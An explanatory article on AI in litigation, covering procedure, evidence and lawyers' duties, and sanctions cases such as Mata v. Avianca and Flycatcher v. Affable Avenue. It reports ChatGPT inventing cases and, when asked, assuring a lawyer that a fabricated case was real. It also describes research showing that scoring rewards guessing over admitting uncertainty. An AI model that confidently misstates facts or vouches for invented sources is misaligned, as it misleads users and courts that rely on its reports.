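# Court cases involving AI systems: liability, evidence and professional responsibility

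## How courts decide questions of liability, evidence and lawyers' duties

AI comes up in court in three main ways. Lawyers, people without lawyers and occasionally judges sign documents containing text that a language model made up. Parties offer an AI system's output as evidence, or a recording that their opponents call a fake. And people who have been harmed sue the company that built an AI system (the developer) or the organisation that used it on them (the deployer). Most of the decisions are American, with some from England and Canada. Judges have decided nearly all of them under rules older than the technology.

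Courts in these cases decide who must pay for a harm, what may count as evidence, and what a lawyer owes the court. One lawsuit can raise all three questions. Suppose a man sues a chatbot's developer over dangerous advice, offers a screenshot of the conversation, and hires a lawyer whose brief cites a decision that does not exist. The judge decides whether the jury may see the screenshot, and the jury decides whether the developer must pay. The judge alone deals with the lawyer, and may fine her while letting her client's claim go ahead.

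### A civil case from complaint to appeal

A tenant whose new electric heater caught fire and burned her hands, for example, becomes a plaintiff by filing a complaint. In it she sets out what she says happened, why the law entitles her to a remedy, and what she wants, usually money. These are all allegations, and even a detailed complaint establishes only that someone has sued.

The heater's manufacturer, now the defendant, generally has 21 days to answer in a US federal court, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists. Before answering, it may file a motion to dismiss, challenging the court's power to hear the case or the plaintiff's connection to the harm. The most important argument in AI cases, though, is that the law recognises no such claim. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would entitle the tenant to anything. If they would not,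 the case ends, though judges often allow the plaintiff to rewrite the complaint and try again. Otherwise the case continues, even though nobody has yet shown that the heater was defective. Lawyers elsewhere may still read the ruling closely, because it can be the first time any judge has accepted a new legal theory.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer the lawyers' questions under oath in sessions called depositions. The tenant might obtain the manufacturer's test reports this way, and a plaintiff suing an AI developer might obtain chat logs or internal safety tests. A party must present this material to the judge or jury before it can prove anything.

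Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no material fact is in real dispute. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *civil actions* guide gives the example of a collision in which the witnesses agree where the cars and stop signs were, so the only question left is the legal one of who had the right of way. If the judge grants the motion in full, one party wins a final victory based on evidence, whereas a dismissal is based on allegations. A judge who denies the motion usually thinks a reasonable jury could find for either side.

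According to U.S. Courts, "the overwhelming majority" of cases end before trial. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which does research for the US Congress, reported a median of 27 months from filing to trial. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, who must reach a unanimous verdict unless the parties agree to accept a non-unanimous one. The verdict settles what happened between the tenant and the manufacturer, but it usually does not bind a jury hearing another customer's case. However, judges sometimes stop a defendant from rearguing a point it has already lost.

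The loser may appeal. Appeal judges read the trial record and do not hear the witnesses again. They look for legal mistakes and mostly accept the jury's view of the facts. They can uphold the result, reverse it, or send the case back to the trial court.

An appeal decision also affects people who were not involved in the heater case. A trial judge's ruling binds the parties, and other judges may follow its reasoning or ignore it. A published decision of a federal court of appeals is precedent that federal trial judges in the states covered by that court must follow on the same point of law, though state judges there generally need not. On federal law, the US Supreme Court binds every court in the country. Injury claims mostly rest on state law, however, and the state's highest court has the final say on that law, even when a federal judge hears the case because the parties come from different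 states and more than $75,000 is at stake. English and Canadian courts also form a hierarchy, and a small-claims tribunal at the bottom binds only the parties in front of it.

Most disputes never produce such a decision, because the parties settle. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff drops the case, usually for money, and the defendant commonly admits nothing. It does not establish whether the allegations were true or whether the law supported the claim, because no judge or jury has decided those questions. The terms often stay secret. A large payment may reflect damning documents, fear of publicity or the cost of a trial, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. Rulings the judge made before the settlement normally keep whatever force they had.

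### Who must pay for a harm

Lawyers call a wrong of this kind a tort. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm through carelessness. The plaintiff must prove all four of its elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) uses the example of a motorist who looks at a phone and causes a crash. If he hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg, her injury is the damage. Drivers owe pedestrians a duty of reasonable care, and he breached it by looking at his phone. To prove causation, she must show that she would have escaped injury if he had been watching the road, and that the injury was a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of his carelessness. Courts are more reluctant to allow negligence claims when the plaintiff has lost only money.

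In a product liability claim, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. The tenant with the burned hands needs to show that a commercial seller sold her the heater, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect injured her. One reason for the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. The defect may be in the assembly of one heater, in the design of the whole line, or in a missing warning. For designs and warnings, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which makes the test similar to negligence. The claim also requires a "product", and although a heater clearly qualifies, whether software does is contested.

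The law of agency can make one person liable for what another does. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car on her rounds, her employer must pay for the damage, but ordinarily not if she hits it on a private weekend trip. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. The software industry uses "AI agent" to mean a program that carries out tasks, but such a program is not a legal agent merely because it is called one.

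### What may count as proof

The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may consider it at all. The jury then decides the weight of admitted evidence, or how much it proves, and may find that it proves nothing.

Suppose the tenant has a voicemail in which, she says, the shop's manager admits that other heaters have caught fire. As the proponent, the party offering the recording, she must authenticate it by showing that it is what she says it is. Under American rules, she needs evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the voice is the manager's. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could be convinced of this, and need not be convinced personally. The tenant's own testimony that she knows his voice is ordinarily enough. The manager, as opponent, can then tell the jury that the recording is a fake, and the jury may believe him.

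To win the case, the tenant must meet a higher standard and persuade the jury by a preponderance of the evidence, which the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* page explains as "more likely than not". English and Canadian lawyers say "on the balance of probabilities". Any probability above 50% is enough. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the voicemail is genuine may therefore have to admit it, because reasonable jurors could put the chance above 50%. Much of the argument over deepfakes concerns this gap between the standard for admitting evidence and the standard for winning.

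Judges themselves decide some questions of admissibility under a stricter standard than the one for authenticity, including whether an expert's methods are reliable enough under Rule 702 of the federal evidence rules. In criminal trials, the prosecution must meet the far heavier burden of proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but an exhibit still needs only the lighter showing of authenticity to reach the jury.

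### What a lawyer owes the court

Judges in these countries decide cases largely by following earlier ones, so legal briefs argue largely by citing them. The citation "995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993)", for example, refers to page 348 of volume 995 of a printed series, with the court and year in brackets. Judges rely on lawyers to have read what they cite. Lawyers owe loyalty to their clients but may not mislead the court on their behalf. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing, including a litigant without a lawyer, certifies under Rule 11 that they have checked its legal claims.

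A judge who finds a breach can impose a sanction: a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs, or in serious cases the loss of the lawsuit. A sanction punishes conduct in the case and does not decide who was right in the underlying dispute. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors of this kind, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some involve fabricated citations, meaning decisions or quotations that do not exist. In 933 matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support, which is harder to catch because the authority exists.

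### Why language models invent text

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would follow the text so far. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example from a customer-service system. After the words "refund order please", the model scores four possible continuations: look up the order (2.5), escalate (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and refuse (−1.0). Raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2%. The program usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without looking anything up. Many products now add a search step that includes real documents in the model's input, but the model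 still generates its answer token by token.

Legal citations are easy to imitate because their form is fixed, but hard to get right because their contents are arbitrary. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The citation looks right, and the volume and page are real, but the case found there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A model cannot infer a case's volume and page from its name, so if it has not retained them from its training text, it can still produce plausible but wrong numbers.

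Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse the same problem using birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They show mathematically that, after the first stage of training, a model's expected error rate on such facts is at least the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth wrong, even if every training document is accurate. This suggests that models will make more errors about routine trial rulings, which may appear once or never, than about famous Supreme Court cases, which appear many thousands of times.

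Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the score. Demir tested for this kind of guessing on legal material. In 1,670 questions he removed the correct description of a cited case, leaving "none of these" as the right answer, and six text-generating models still chose a wrong description in 38 to 86% of them. These were mostly cheaper models running with little reasoning and no search, so the strongest systems may well do better.

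Newer models have not improved steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive models, each the free default in ChatGPT at the time. Invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models from 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, out of the general-knowledge questions it fails to answer correctly. In September the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of this test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

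The random draw also explains why the same question can get different answers. Engineers can switch it off so the program always picks the highest-scoring token, but answers on commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change a total slightly, and the number of requests a server handles together affects that order. A slight difference can change which token the program picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

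The effect can change a model's conclusion as well as its wording. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three 2024 models on 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split, asking each model about each case 20 times with random sampling turned off. The most stable model changed its choice of winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, and the least stable did so on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to each argument.

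Current models can still answer the same request differently. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a test in which each of 70 requests was sent five times in one day to several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For both of these models, the wording varied on all 70 requests and the conclusion varied on 6 to 11, depending on the model and the service that supplied it. Suzuki, whose company built a system meant to avoid the problem, got identical output every time over two days from an openly available model on a server he controlled. A party who wants to repeat an AI analysis in court may therefore need the same model, hardware and settings as well as the original question.

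## Invented case citations: Mata v. Avianca

On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. It was the first such case to attract wide attention. By June 2026, other courts had cited it more than 260 times, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Roberto Mata sued Avianca in a state court, alleging that a metal serving cart hit his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court because a treaty on international air travel, the Montreal Convention, governs such injuries. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not licensed to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, put his name on the filings while Schwartz kept doing the work. In January 2023 Avianca asked the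 court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the treaty's two-year deadline for suing.

Schwartz wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. He had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, and it produced a general discussion that concluded in his favour but cited no cases. He then typed "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT described decisions that do not exist.

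Schwartz put the invented cases in a brief, which LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury and filed on 1 March. LoDuca had checked the brief's style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven that were missing. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief. Castel searched for the decisions and could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine.

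LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca filed a sworn statement, which Schwartz had written, attaching purported copies of eight of the nine decisions. ChatGPT had generated six of them. The statement described the source only as an "online database".

The invented opinion in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* carried the names of three real appeals judges. It began as a claim over the death of George Varghese, then became a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had refused to let him board. It cited other decisions that do not exist and ended without a conclusion. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

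In May Castel ordered both lawyers to show cause, or explain, why he should not punish them. On 25 May Schwartz first admitted using ChatGPT, and both men testified and expressed remorse at a hearing on 8 June. In a separate ruling on the day of the fine, Castel dismissed Mata's injury claim because it was filed too late.

### Why the judge found bad faith

To punish the two men, Castel had to find subjective bad faith, which concerns what a lawyer actually knew or intended. Carelessness alone was not enough. A lawyer also acts in bad faith if he is aware of a high probability that something is false and deliberately avoids finding out.

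Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full *Varghese* opinion and "couldn't find it". He had read Avianca's brief, and he understood from the April orders that the judge could not find the cases either. He still prepared the sworn statement without mentioning his failed search. He later told the court that ChatGPT had merely "supplemented" his research, though it was the only source of his substantive arguments. He also gave conflicting accounts of why he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT's output described the case as real and available on the main legal databases. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would have been merely unreasonable, and his formal finding of bad faith against Schwartz relies only on conduct from 25 April or later.

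The bad-faith finding against LoDuca begins with the original brief. A poor check might have been only unreasonable, but LoDuca did not check the brief at all, even though he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. He later swore to a statement he knew nothing about and lied about his vacation. An early confession would therefore have helped Schwartz more than LoDuca, although Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if both had admitted the truth in March or April.

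The $5,000 was a joint penalty, so the court could collect all of it from either lawyer or from the firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. Castel also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He did not order an apology, because he thought a compelled one would be insincere. The fine was small partly because the rule he used limits penalties to what is needed to deter repetition. The publicity had already embarrassed the lawyers, who had clean records and had not acted for money, and the firm had arranged training.

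### The court's powers to punish

Castel considered three powers to sanction the lawyers, the main one being Rule 11. Under that rule, the signer of a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable argument for changing it. An invented opinion is not existing law, and the certification also covers "later advocating" the filing, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again.

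The state of mind required under Rule 11 depends on whether the opponent or the judge raises the problem. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the lawyer does neither, the judge may impose a sanction for objectively unreasonable conduct, even if the mistake was honest. When the judge acts alone, as Castel did, the lawyer gets no grace period, so the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, requires subjective bad faith. Any fine then goes to the court, because a judge can award the opponent's costs under Rule 11 only if the opponent asks.

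Under Rule 11, lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in February 2026 that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated authority had broken the rule, though it released one of them from further sanctions.

A court's inherent power to punish abuse of its process does not come from a written rule. It also requires bad faith, and judges are supposed to use it sparingly. They can use it to punish misconduct unrelated to signing a filing, such as lying at a hearing. Castel relied on it as an alternative ground for the sanctions, in case Rule 11 did not support them.

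A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets a court make a lawyer pay the extra costs of multiplying the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". The Second Circuit also requires bad faith, while some other appeals courts accept recklessness. The statute does not apply to self-represented litigants. Castel declined to use it, reasoning that the fake cases had done several kinds of harm but had not caused delay, although he had spent two months getting copies of the cases and then the truth about them.

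Appeals courts can also discipline lawyers who appear before them for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". In February 2026 Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, fined a Texas lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 on that ground and under the court's inherent power. Hersh's brief, which challenged sanctions against a colleague, contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". When asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments, which the judges did not believe. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

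### Professional duties under Formal Opinion 512

State authorities can discipline lawyers separately from any sanction in the lawsuit. They apply state rules of professional conduct, which mostly follow a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but courts cite it.

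The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot do, but not to become experts in it. Schwartz failed in this duty when he mistook ChatGPT for a search engine. The duty of candour requires lawyers to check AI output before giving it to a court, and to correct any false statement they have already made. The duty of supervision requires lawyers who manage a firm to set clear policies on AI and train staff to follow them.

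Even when a tool's output is accurate, using it can put confidential information at risk, because some tools learn from what users type and could later reveal it to others. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the contract with the client is not enough. In the opinion's example on fees, a lawyer who bills by the hour spends 15 minutes giving a program the facts for a draft. She may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours she would have needed to write it without the program.

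The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, because how much is enough depends on the tool and the task. The Sixth Circuit was stricter about court filings in *United States v. Farris* (2026), telling lawyers to examine "the accuracy of every citation" they present.

### What a sufficient check consists of

The first step is to look up the citation in a database of court records and check that the name, court and date match. For *Varghese*, this would have taken a minute and shown that the volume and page belong to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Schwartz knew that free websites offered such a search. The non-profit Free Law Project runs such a site, CourtListener, whose programming interface can check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million on record.

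Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that looking up a citation catches only cases that do not exist. Someone must also read the decision to see whether it contains the quoted words and supports the point. The lawyer then needs a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. A lawyer who knows the client's position must still judge whether the argument helps. Asking the chatbot whether its cases are real adds nothing, because it generates that answer the same way it generated the citation.

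Even professional databases can contain fake opinions. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main research services, imported its full text and added links from its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Both replaced the text with an image within days.

### How many cases there are

Figures on how far the problem has spread usually come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It listed 1,455 decisions worldwide on 17 May 2026. The count was 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &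 Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and if the court discussed this in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning. In the October data, Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 of them marked as carrying a professional sanction. Among entries with a payment, the median was $3,000.

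Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or about 59%. Under Rule 11's test of reasonable inquiry, a judge can consider their lack of legal training. Outcomes have varied from the start. In May 2023, a month before Castel's ruling, an Australian appeal court noted that a self-represented man's authorities were fictitious, dismissed his appeal and imposed no penalty. In June, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees.

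The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations. Nobody knows how many such filings there are, and an invented citation is counted only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. American cases are also easier to find because US court records are more accessible.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by mid-October 2026. But the worldwide quarterly total fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the fourth stood at 117 when Robert wrote. Charlotin attributes the fall to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The fall is probably overstated. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than it then held for the whole fourth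 quarter, so he still seems to have been adding older decisions. Judges may also rule months after a filing. A real decline in wholly invented cases is plausible, but false quotations from real cases are harder to spot, and Elrod wrote in February that the problem now often takes that form.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's data to study the lawyers involved. She downloaded the American entries in October 2025 and excluded self-represented litigants and expert witnesses, which left 114 cases from June 2023 onwards. She read the court orders to see which side had filed the errors and looked up the size of each law firm, sometimes having to guess whether a lawyer worked alone.

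Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50% were lawyers practising alone and 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest were in matters such as bankruptcy that do not divide clearly into plaintiff and defendant. Five lawyers appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

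Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case is a small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That describes who gets caught, but it does not show that lawyers in small firms make more mistakes. To show that, she would need to know what share of court filings small firms produce and how many of those involve AI. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing. Her explanation is still reasonable: lawyers on their own have less time, less help and often cheaper research subscriptions, as Schwartz did.

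### Errors from specialist legal tools

Paid AI tools designed for legal research include a search step that makes wholly invented cases less likely, but the language model can still attribute made-up quotations to real cases.

That happened in *Farris*, decided in April 2026. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer whom the court had appointed to represent a man convicted of drug offences, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI system, to produce a first draft. He worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The sources cited were all genuine, but the judges found three quotations that did not appear in them. The brief also claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence, when it had upheld it.

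Howe immediately admitted everything and had not been disciplined in 40 years. The Sixth Circuit thanked him for his candour and did not fine him, but it refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs. The judges warned that AI tools need checking even when they come from "trusted legal technology providers".

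In January 2026, Mark Kearney, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, ordered a lawyer to pay $4,000 to a non-profit legal service over at least eight invented citations, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). In Charlotin's October data, 117 of the 587 entries on American lawyers named a tool. Vaquill AI counted about 57 that mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 that mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

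The best-known error rates for these products come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested 2024 versions of tools from Lexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and found hallucinations in 17 to 33% of answers. Both companies have since released new products, so these rates are out of date. They also aren't rates of invented cases, because the study counted any answer that misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. A newer test by Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, examined whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that later courts had set aside, none of which a citation lookup would catch.

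### Whether courts need new rules

Some judges have responded by requiring people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that everyone filing a document certify either that it was prepared without generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text. Many of the 13 public comments objected that lawyers already had to be accurate, and the court dropped the plan. In *Fletcher*, Elrod repeated that the existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases but acknowledged that the problem was getting worse.

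Disclosure rules also have to define what counts as using AI. The lawyer Carolyn Elefant asked the Fifth Circuit whether a lawyer "uses" AI if she reads a suggested sentence and rejects it, or accepts it and later rewrites most of it. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* repeats her question to argue against a similar state bill. Any definition may leave out the conduct that matters, such as Schwartz's use of ChatGPT for research. An order by Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, requires a certification from people who prepare filings with generative AI but not from those who use it for research, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

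New York's state courts adopted a rule that does not require disclosure of AI use. Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026) reported that the courts' advisory committee preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper". The rule took effect on 1 June 2026. According to LexBlog (2026), it allows AI and requires lawyers to verify that their filings contain no fabricated material. An accompanying model rule addresses "every attorney or party", which includes people without lawyers.

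Several local courts in Florida had introduced their own disclosure and certification requirements. The Supreme Court of Florida banned these in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) in favour of a single state rule. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can penalise a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it close to absurd that a court had to put the citation requirement in writing.

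The new wording may add to Florida's older requirement that a filing have "good grounds", which applies only to the best of the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief". The new sentence has no such qualification, so a signer who honestly believed an invented case was real has still made a false representation. Castel had to investigate what the signers knew, but judges applying the new wording may not need to. There is still some doubt about whether a real case, correctly quoted, is "accurately cited" if it does not support the argument.

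The objection that existing duties are enough is strong for lawyers. LoDuca had already signed under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases, and he would probably have signed an AI certificate just as easily. The objection is weaker for self-represented litigants, who may never have heard of Rule 11 or known that a chatbot can invent a case. A plain sentence on a court form might lead some of them to look up their citations.

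## Heavier penalties for unchecked filings: Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue and Ayinde v Haringey

The lawyers in *Mata* paid $5,000, and their client lost for an unrelated reason. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, the client lost because of its lawyer's fabricated citations. On 5 February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla, of the same New York court, entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, which Steven Feldman represented. A defendant who receives a default judgment loses without the court considering its defence. Courts mostly use these judgments against defendants who ignore a lawsuit.

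Two related companies, Flycatcher Corp. and Flycatcher Toys, had sued Affable and more than a dozen others, alleging trademark infringement and fostering the sale of stolen goods, among other things. On 20 June 2025 Feldman asked the court to dismiss the claims against Affable. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that Feldman's brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real cases that did not contain the words quoted from them. He emailed Feldman a list and asked him to withdraw the brief.

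Feldman blamed a research subscription he had given up and asked MacMull to check a new draft for him. MacMull refused, and Feldman then falsely wrote that he had already told the court about the errors. On 26 June MacMull told the court himself, and Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him.

Feldman's reply came a day late. It quoted Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* at length and compared lawyers to the scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. It also contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*, using a quotation that came from a law firm's web article about the case and does not appear in Castel's ruling. On 18 July Failla warned Feldman that every lawyer must know how to confirm without AI that a case exists. Three weeks later Feldman filed a proposed reply brief citing *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, another invented case. He had meant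 a different *Himmelstein*, which he had cited in an earlier letter. Failla then warned him that she was considering a default judgment.

On 22 August Feldman testified under oath. He said he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features, and then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review. He thought these programs had introduced the errors. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and said he had lacked the time to visit a law library with free access to Westlaw and Lexis. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were invented, he replied that the figure was 14 out of 60. She found most of his testimony incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the citations. Even by his own account, he had broken Rule 11 by citing cases without reading them.

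### The test for ending a case

When deciding whether to end a case as a punishment, a federal judge in New York generally weighs five factors: whether the lawyer acted in intentional bad faith, how much the misconduct harmed the other side, whether it was part of a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. The judge must also consider milder penalties, and an appeals court will usually reverse a judge who does not.

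Failla decided all five factors against Feldman. On bad faith, she used the same test as Castel and found that Feldman either knew his way of using AI would produce false citations or was aware of a high probability that it would. She put particular weight on the pattern, since he filed two more documents with false citations after MacMull's email. The evidence of harm was weaker. Failla pointed to the time and money that she and the other parties spent on the false citations, which Feldman could have repaid.

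After dealing with the remaining defendants, the judge will decide how much Affable owes. Law360's case page, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. et al v. Affable Avenue LLC et al*, showed no appeal as of May 2026. Affable would ordinarily have to wait for the damages ruling before appealing, because federal appeals courts mostly review final judgments.

Failla also let MacMull claim his fees from Feldman. Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* that in October 2026 a New York federal judge who had ended a case because of AI-generated citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. The payment is almost certainly MacMull's fee award, since the details match *Flycatcher*.

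### From disqualification to suspension

A judge can also remove the lawyers and let the client continue the case. Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama did this in *Johnson v. Dunn* in July 2025. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Dunn's lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, had filed two motions containing five citations invented by ChatGPT. Manasco publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers, disqualified them from the case, published her order and referred them to the state bar. She decided against suspending them from practice in her court because of the results of an independent investigation the firm had commissioned.

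Manasco relied on her inherent power because Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions like these, and Alabama's conduct rule on false statements to a court covers only those the lawyer knows to be false, according to *Johnson v. Dunn*, a summary by the legal research company Midpage. She called the lapse "spectacularly unforced". Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that the firm's repeated internal warnings about AI made matters worse for the three lawyers.

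In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The lawyer had relied on fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings.

Federal appeals courts can punish a frivolous appeal under Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, even if the lawyer acted in good faith. The Tenth Circuit did so in February 2026 in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, where a lawyer's brief cited seven cases invented by ChatGPT. She said she had not meant to mislead anyone, but courts judge conduct objectively under Rule 38, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explained.

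A month later the Sixth Circuit went further. Glenn Whiting had sued over an incident at a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, and his lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, filed briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The court ordered them to provide copies of every case they cited, and to say who wrote the briefs, whether they used AI and how they checked the citations. They replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it.

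In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) had to decide whether Rule 38 applied. The rule covers a frivolous "appeal", and he thought some genuine case law might have supported Whiting's appeal. He held that an appeal is also frivolous if the arguments actually made in it are frivolous. Otherwise, judges would have to work out better arguments for the losing side before they could call its appeal frivolous.

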